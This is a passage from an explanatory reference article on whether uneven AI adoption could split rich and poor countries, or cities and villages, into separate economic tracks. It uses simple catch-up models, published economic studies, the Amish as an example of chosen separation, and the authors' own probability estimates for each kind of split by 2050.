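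Africa has the beginnings of a regional AI regulator. Smart Africa, an alliance of 42 countries, has set up an Africa AI Council, and 49 African countries endorsed a joint declaration on AI in Kigali in April 2025. But the declaration isn't binding, and governments would have to give up some control over what their ministries buy. A regional regulator could also be slow, and suppliers would have one office to lobby instead of dozens.

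Poor countries are mostly absent from international AI rule-making, and cooperation could give them more say. The World Bank cites a United Nations analysis of seven international AI agreements and initiatives outside the UN system. Seven rich countries had joined all of them and 118 countries had joined none, including at least 44 of Africa's 54. Kenya was the only African founding member of the network of government AI safety institutes that started in 2024. Joining such groups gives a country access to test methods and early warnings, but the country needs staff with time to attend meetings and use this information.

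A regional laboratory would still depend on people in each place. It could test whether a model gives the right dose of armyworm spray, and perhaps whether it does so in Swahili. But someone would have to go and ask a farmer near Nyeri whether she understood the answer in Kikuyu and whether the shop there sold the product.

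## Could societies split into separate tracks?

Separate tracks would be a lasting split in which groups differ in technology, income and institutions, and few people or gains cross between them. The late electrification of American farms did not cause such a split. Farms got electricity about 25 years later than towns, and rural families lived quite differently from urban ones for a generation, but then the farms caught up.

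A gap between two groups becomes a split when it meets four conditions:

- The distance keeps growing. The poorer group falls further behind year after year instead of settling at some fraction of the richer group's income.
- Little crosses. Few people, goods or ideas move between the groups, so gains on one side don't reach the other.
- Institutions diverge. Schools, courts and regulators become so different that a qualification or contract from one side means little on the other.
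- The split is hard to reverse. Even a determined government could not close it within a generation.

North and South Korea meet all four conditions. They were one country until 1945, but South Koreans now earn more than twenty times as much as North Koreans, and hardly anyone crosses the border. A war and a closed border caused that split. Delays in the spread of AI would have to cause a similar split on their own, while borders stayed open.

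### How a short delay can cost more than a long one

Suppose income at the frontier grows at a rate g, and another place earns today what the frontier earned D years ago. If the frontier's income is A·e^(gt), the other place's is A·e^(g(t − D)). Dividing the second by the first gives:

relative income = e^(−gD)

With 2 percent annual growth, a place that lags the frontier by 20 years has e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, of the frontier's income. A 5-year lag at 8 percent growth gives the same ratio. If AI made the frontier grow four times as fast, a place would have to cut its lag to a quarter to keep its relative position.

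By the estimates given earlier, half of adults in African villages with a signal will use AI 9 to 19 years later than half of adults in rich cities. If village incomes lagged by the same number of years, they would be 68 to 84 percent of frontier incomes at 2 percent growth, but only 22 to 49 percent at 8 percent growth.

The formula assumes that a place follows the frontier's exact path, only later. Under that assumption the gap can become large, but it stops widening D years after the frontier speeds up, because the follower then speeds up too. The formula also ignores how much a place uses a technology. The West's lead in adopting new technologies had shrunk to about three years by the 1980s. At 2 percent growth, a lag that short would leave other countries at 94 percent of Western income. In 2000 they were at about 14 percent, partly because they used the technologies much less.

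A catch-up model drops the fixed lag. Let A be the frontier's income and B the other place's, and suppose the place closes a fraction k of the gap each year, so that B grows by k·(A − B). Its relative income, x = B/A, then changes each year by:

k·(1 − x) − g·x

The first term is the relative income the place gains by catching up, and the second is what it loses as the frontier moves away. They balance when x = k/(k + g). With k at 5 percent, the place's income settles at 71 percent of the frontier's if the frontier grows at 2 percent, and at 33 percent if it grows at 10 percent. If frontier growth rose from 2 to 10 percent, relative income would cover half the distance to its new level in less than five years.

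| Frontier growth per year | 5-year lag | 20-year lag | Closes 5% of the gap a year | Closes 1% of the gap a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 71% | 33% |
| 5% | 78% | 37% | 50% | 17% |
| 8% | 67% | 20% | 38% | 11% |
| 10% | 61% | 14% | 33% | 9% |

A k of 5 percent is realistic only for places that are already fairly rich. For a country with a tenth of the frontier's income, 5 percent of the gap is 45 percent of its own income, and no country has kept up growth of 45 percent a year. If such a country grew by 10 percent a year, roughly as China did in its fastest decades, k would be 1.1 percent. So the last column is closer to a good outcome for a poor country.

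The model also holds k fixed while growth at the frontier speeds up, although AI could make copying easier too. If frontier growth rose from 2 to 10 percent and k rose from 5 to 25 percent, the place would stay at 71 percent of the frontier. Much of the disagreement about AI and global inequality is about whether AI will speed up imitation as much as innovation. It probably speeds up the parts of imitation that depend on knowledge, such as engineering or crop advice, much more than building power lines or accumulating savings.

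A place can also get richer while falling behind. In the example with k at 5 percent, 20 years of 10 percent growth at the frontier would leave the place with 35 percent of the frontier's income. It would still be 3.6 times as rich as at the start, compared with 1.5 times if the frontier had kept growing at 2 percent. But both formulas leave out trade, migration and ownership, through which a fast frontier could make a poor country poorer in absolute terms.

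### How AI could push countries apart

Poor countries mostly sell the world cheap labour and natural resources. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) argues that AI could reduce the need for both, so that the prices of these countries' exports fall relative to their imports.

Korinek and Stiglitz show how this works with a simple model in which rich countries combine skilled labour, L, with imported natural resources, N, to produce world output:

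Y = L^γ · N^(1 − γ)

In competitive markets, countries that export the resources earn a share 1 − γ of world output. Suppose a new technology raises output by 10 percent but cuts that share from 20 to 15 percent. The exporters' income falls from 20 units to 16.5, a loss of 17.5 percent, even though the world is richer. Output would have to rise by a third for the exporters to break even.

When winners and losers live in the same country, its government can tax the winners and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this between countries on the necessary scale, and that governments care mainly about their own citizens. An entire country could therefore lose from technical progress and stay worse off.

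They also say that the size of AI's effects is highly uncertain, and that China, for example, may have changed enough to be among the winners. Their paper is from 2021, before ChatGPT, and much of it is about machines that replace cheap manual labour. Generative AI has so far mostly replaced office work, which poor countries have less of. The argument would be much stronger if AI spread to manual work.

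AI could also close off the route by which several poor countries became rich. For about fifty years, countries in East Asia and elsewhere grew by exporting manufactured goods, and their workers and managers learned from having to meet foreign buyers' standards. AI is now starting to replace jobs in call centres and software services, which looked like a similar route for countries that missed out on manufacturing. An OECD paper, *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), adds that poor countries have few knowledge-intensive services, where most of the gains from AI occur. They may find it harder to build up the sector that would let them benefit.

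Skilled people may leave as well. AI companies cluster where there are already specialists and investors, which attracts more of both. Suppose a country trains 1,000 engineers a year and loses 8 percent of its engineers each year, 3 percent to retirement and 5 percent to emigration. The number of engineers settles at 12,500. If emigration doubles to 10 percent, it settles at about 7,700. The country then has fewer people who can adapt foreign technology, which lowers k. However, fewer engineers might emigrate if AI replaced junior engineers in rich countries, and some can work for foreign clients without moving.

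Emigrants also keep countries connected, which makes a split less likely but exposes their families to shocks elsewhere. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, 2026) estimates how exposed jobs in 141 countries are to frontier AI. Tajikistan's own exposure is below average, but money sent home from Russia equals 37 percent of its GDP, and Russia's exposure is high. With that money included, Tajikistan's exposure is above average. If AI cut Tajik workers' earnings in Russia by a tenth, their families would lose the equivalent of 3.7 percent of Tajikistan's GDP. But many Tajiks in Russia do manual work, so they may be less exposed than the average Russian worker.

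### Who owns the AI?

The forum post *What will AI do to global inequality* uses a standard model of trade to separate wages from profits. In this model, trade equalises the pay of each type of worker everywhere, so rich countries are richer only because more of their workers are skilled. If AI can do skilled work without limit, skilled pay falls until it matches unskilled pay, and wages in rich and poor countries converge.

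But incomes diverge, because the profits from AI go to whoever owns the models, chips and data centres. The post assumes that the North gets 80 percent of these profits. It finds that the South, which now owns a low single-digit share of the world's AI capital, would need about two-thirds of the profits to keep the income gap from widening.

In a hypothetical example, the North has 20 people and the South 80, and Northerners start out three times as rich. AI then equalises wages at 1 unit per person and earns its owners another 100 units.

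| South's share of AI profits | Northern income per person | Southern income per person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.85 | 1.04 | 5.6 |
| 20% | 5.00 | 1.25 | 4.0 |
| 34% | 4.30 | 1.43 | 3.0 |

Here the South needs about a third of the profits, not two-thirds, to keep the gap at its original size. The threshold depends heavily on how unequal the groups were at the start and how large the profits are, so the post's figure is best read as an illustration.

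The post lists the model's other limits. Skills explain only about half of the income differences between countries, and the model leaves out growth over time. AI might also make skilled workers more valuable instead of replacing them, which would favour the North. If AI companies compete fiercely, prices will fall towards the cost of running the models, and most of the gains will go to users everywhere.

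Building data centres in poor countries would not change who gets the profits, because a foreign owner pays a fairly fixed amount for land and electricity and keeps the rest. Taxes could redistribute some of the profits, but *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxes on AI use, notes that a few rich countries can tax both the chips and the main AI companies.

### Would equal access be enough?

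*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), models AI's effect on the world economy. The effect on each country depends on how exposed its industries are, how well prepared it is, and whether it can get the data and technology it needs. Better preparedness and access in poor countries narrowed the difference in growth between them and rich countries in the model, but did not remove it.

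One likely reason is that access to AI doesn't change what work people do. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could either automate or greatly help with 32.9 percent of jobs in high-income countries and 20.7 percent in other countries. Suppose everyone got the best AI free and it raised output in all of those jobs by 30 percent. If exposed jobs produce as much as other jobs do, income would rise by 9.9 percent in rich countries and 6.2 percent in poorer ones. The ratio of rich-country to poorer-country income would grow by about 3.5 percent, which is small compared with the existing gap, so free AI for everyone would not split the world into separate tracks.

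The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, cites an estimate that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. This difference would be serious if AI added a lot to growth. If AI added 1 percentage point to annual growth in rich countries and 0.5 in poor ones, the income gap between them after 20 years would be about 10 percent wider than without AI. If it added 6 points and 3 points, the gap would be about 80 percent wider.

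### The UN's warning of a "Next Great Divergence"

The best-known argument that AI could widen the gaps between countries comes from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025) argues that AI could start another Great Divergence, the name historians give to the rapid rise of industrial countries' incomes in the nineteenth century.

Schellekens points to two gaps between rich and poor countries. The capability gap means rich countries can use AI to raise productivity, improve health care and run better public services, while poor ones lack the electricity, skills and data to do the same. The vulnerability gap means poor countries also have less protection when AI causes harm. A rich government can pay to retrain displaced workers, for example, while the Philippines or Viet Nam may not have the money. Schellekens also expects weak regulators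 to leave poor countries dependent on foreign systems that they cannot inspect.

The two gaps would reinforce each other. A country that loses outsourcing jobs collects less tax, has less to spend on schools and power, and so gains less from the next generation of AI. New Zealand economists Asha Sundaram and Dennis Wesselbaum call a similar outcome an "AI-poverty trap", according to Scoop's *Economists Urge Action To Prevent 'AI Poverty Traps'*. Such a trap would meet the condition that a split is hard to reverse.

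UNDP makes a good case that these mechanisms exist, but it doesn't estimate how strong they are. Its comparison of countries relies on an IMF index of how prepared each country was for AI in 2023, which mostly measures things that rich countries already have. Their high scores are therefore unsurprising and don't show whether the gap will grow. UNDP does not regard divergence as inevitable, either. Its shorter essay, *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), recommends investing in basic skills and sharing computing power and data among neighbouring countries. It warns against repeating the One Laptop per Child programme, which gave schools computers without trained teachers or suitable lessons, so that many went unused.

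### Have poor countries been catching up?

The recent record is more encouraging than the nineteenth century's. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) compares each country's income with its growth over the following ten years to test whether poorer countries grow faster. Incomes diverged at 0.5 percent a year between 1985 and 1995, but converged at 0.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2015.

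At that rate of convergence, a country with a tenth of another's income grows about 1.6 percentage points faster. The two countries' incomes therefore move closer together rather than splitting apart, but a tenfold gap takes about a century to shrink to a threefold one.

Institutions converged too. Kremer and colleagues found that countries had become more alike on 17 of the 20 measures that could be compared over time, which covered things such as education, government finances and political rights. Countries had also become more alike on eight of ten measures of culture, such as attitudes to work and family. Poor countries' scores mostly moved towards those of rich countries. If technology gaps made institutions drift apart, some sign of it should have appeared during the three decades in which computers and the internet spread.

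Nobody knows whether this convergence will last, and several economists doubt how much of it was real catching up:

- The critique *Converging to Converge* argues that the result depends on ignoring permanent differences between countries. Kremer and colleagues reply in advance that adjusting for those differences removes exactly the variation that matters, since the question is whether poor countries are catching up with rich ones and not with their own long-run level.
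- Imam (2026), in *Convergence from Above*, estimates that about a third of measured convergence between 1960 and 2019 came from slowing growth in countries near the top.
- Johnson and Papageorgiou argue in VoxEU's *It's too soon for optimism about convergence* that countries form "clubs", which converge internally while the clubs' average incomes move apart.

The clubs are the closest thing to separate tracks, though they differ in income and aren't necessarily cut off from one another. Imam's finding matters more for AI. Kremer and colleagues also found that the richest quarter of countries have grown more slowly than the rest since the 1990s, so part of the convergence came from slow growth in rich countries. If a poor country grows 1.6 points faster than a rich one, and AI then adds 2 points to the rich country's growth and nothing to the poor one's, the rich country will grow 0.4 points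 faster and the income gap will widen.

Poor countries can also invest in physical capital and schooling without closing the income gap. Verma (2024), in *Revisiting Global Income Convergence in the 21st Century*, found that between 1980 and 2000 they were catching up in both. But they were losing ground in total factor productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from a given amount of capital and labour, and the two trends roughly cancelled out. AI is likely to affect productivity most directly. If the gains go mainly to rich countries, new schools and power stations in poor ones may again not be enough for them to catch up.

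Developing economies other than China and India are losing nearly a decade of progress in catching up with rich ones, according to the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that by the end of 2026, a quarter of developing economies, a third of low-income ones, and half of those affected by conflict or fragile government will be poorer than before the pandemic. The World Bank blames a series of shocks, including this year's energy crisis, and AI played little part. The losses still matter for the spread of AI because they leave governments with less money for power lines and teachers.

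### What could keep countries together

AI may let countries leapfrog, or skip a stage that richer countries went through. Many Kenyans went straight to mobile money without having a bank branch nearby. Leapfrogging works when the new technology fills in for something that is missing. A chatbot can replace an agronomist, an accountant or a tutor, but not a power line or a loan.

The World Bank goes further and claims that AI can do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. It mostly means access to expertise, where the claim is more plausible than it is for income. Training enough farm advisers to meet Kenya's recommended ratio could take decades, but an AI service could answer most farmers' questions there within a few years if they had phones. It's less clear how much richer that would make them. A century of growth at 2 percent multiplies income about sevenfold, and doing that in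 ten years would take growth of more than 20 percent a year. The Bank itself acknowledges that firm evidence of AI speeding up economic growth is hard to find.

The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, warned in June that AI "could widen rather than narrow the gap between rich and poor countries", as Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reported. In August, he told developing economies to seize the opportunity, in the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). The two statements are consistent because the warning applied to countries that lack the conditions to benefit from AI.

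Cheap copies of leading models are stronger evidence against a split. Companies publish models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen for anyone to download and adapt, so a poor country can have a good model without spending billions of dollars. If the best free model trails the frontier by a year and the frontier grows by 10 percent a year, then by the first formula the loss is about 10 percent of income, far less than the loss from waiting 15 years for phones and electricity. This lag would grow if companies stopped publishing their models or if a government banned their export.

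Free models help less with agents, because agents use far more computing power than chatbots. *Position* describes "agentic inequality", in which people differ in whether they have AI agents, how good the agents are, and how many they can run. An engineer in Seattle might direct 50 agents while an equally skilled one in Lagos can afford two, even if both use the same model.

### City and countryside

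A lasting split is less likely between city and village than between countries, mainly because people can move within a country. Rural American counties that got electricity early did not end up much richer than those that got it late, but they did end up with more people, probably because many people left the late counties for places with better prospects. A Malawian farmer cannot move to Norway as easily, so a similar delay between countries leads to a difference in income.

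Cities and villages also share a government, a currency and courts, and cities' taxes can pay for rural roads, schools and power lines. The United States used this mechanism when the federal government lent money for rural power lines. Korinek and Stiglitz find that it is missing between countries.

Redistribution works much less well in poor countries, where governments collect little tax. Suppose a low-income country's capital closes 5 percent of its income gap with the frontier each year and its villages close 1 percent. If frontier income grows at 2 percent a year, the capital's income eventually settles at about twice the villages'. If it grows at 10 percent, the ratio settles at nearly four, because both fall further behind the frontier but the villages fall further than the capital. Office workers in Nairobi could come to have more in common with office workers in London than with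 farmers in Turkana, in Kenya's far north.

The two tracks would still be connected, because young people would move to the capital and send money home, and villages would sell food to the city. But the people who leave are usually the best educated, so migration helps families while villages lose the people most able to use AI. In Asia and the Pacific, only about one in four urban residents and fewer than one in five rural ones can do a basic spreadsheet calculation, according to UNDP. The gap between city and village is smaller than it might seem, and in most places few people in either have such skills.

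### Distance that people choose

Some groups stay behind by choice. The Old Order Amish, a Christian community of roughly 400,000 people, mostly in the United States, refuse many modern technologies. Each church district sets its own rules. Most forbid members to own cars or connect their homes to the electricity grid, but allow them to ride in a neighbour's car, and many allow batteries or solar panels. Several families may share a telephone in a shed by the road, where it doesn't interrupt meals. Members sometimes try a new device before the district decides whether it would weaken the community.

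The Amish differ from their neighbours in technology and institutions, and the difference in technology grows every year. But they sell furniture and food to outsiders, work on their building sites and use their hospitals, so the two societies still exchange a great deal. Amish districts can also change their rules. The Amish therefore meet perhaps two of the four conditions for a split.

People choose a separate track when they know what they are turning down, could afford to accept it, and can change their minds. A Kenyan farmer without a smartphone meets none of these conditions, even if she says she has no use for AI. Rural Americans are somewhere in between. Most could use a chatbot tomorrow, and their low use is probably partly a choice based on distrust.

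When a group chooses to separate, some members have less choice than others. Amish children usually leave school after the eighth grade, at about 14, which the US Supreme Court allowed in 1972. They decide as young adults whether to join the church, and most do, but those who want to leave must look for work without a high school education. Similarly, a government that blocks foreign AI chooses for its citizens, who may have no say.

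A family that chooses not to use AI could also lose access to money and medicine if banks, clinics and tax offices served the public only through AI. Governments could prevent this cheaply by requiring essential services to keep a phone line or counter staffed by people. That would also help villagers who can't get online.

### How likely is each kind of split?

The estimates below are this reference's own rough judgements. "Split" means that a difference meets all four conditions by 2050.

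| Outcome by 2050 | Chance | What the judgement rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A wider income gap between rich and low-income countries than in 2026, with or without a split | About 65% | Slow growth of power, phones and credit; AI profits concentrated in rich countries; the lost decade of the 2020s |
| A split between rich countries and some of the poorest or most conflict-ridden ones | About 20% | Growth at the frontier, and whether borders and AI suppliers stay open |
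| A split between rich countries and most middle-income ones | Under 5% | Heavy trade, widespread phones, and AI use that already reaches a large minority |
| A split between city and countryside in a typical low-income country | About 10% | Free movement within the country, against weak tax systems |
| A split between city and countryside in a typical rich country | Under 2% | Free movement, shared institutions and public spending |
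| Small communities that choose to avoid most AI | Nearly certain | The Amish and similar groups already do this with other technologies |

The 20 percent estimate is based on an assumed 40 percent chance that the frontier grows by at least 8 percent a year for a decade or more before 2050. If that happens, the chance of a split with some poor countries is perhaps 40 percent, because even a short lag would then be very costly. If it doesn't, the chance is perhaps 10 percent. The combined chance is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.22, or about 20 percent.

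Both chances are well below half because even very poor countries are connected to the rest of the world. They have mobile phones, foreign trade and citizens working abroad, and anyone with an internet connection can download a free model. A full split would probably need a political cause as well, such as a war, a closed border or a ban on supplying AI to a particular country. Countries at war are the most at risk because they are already losing income, skilled people and working institutions.

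Growth figures would give an early warning of a split. In June 2026 the World Bank forecast 2026 growth of 5.4 percent in low-income countries and 1.5 percent in high-income ones. Population is growing much faster in low-income countries, so their lead in growth per person is only about 1.5 percentage points, and part of that is probably recovery from earlier slumps. If AI pushed growth in rich countries above 4 percent for several years while growth in low-income countries stayed the same, the income gap would start to widen again.
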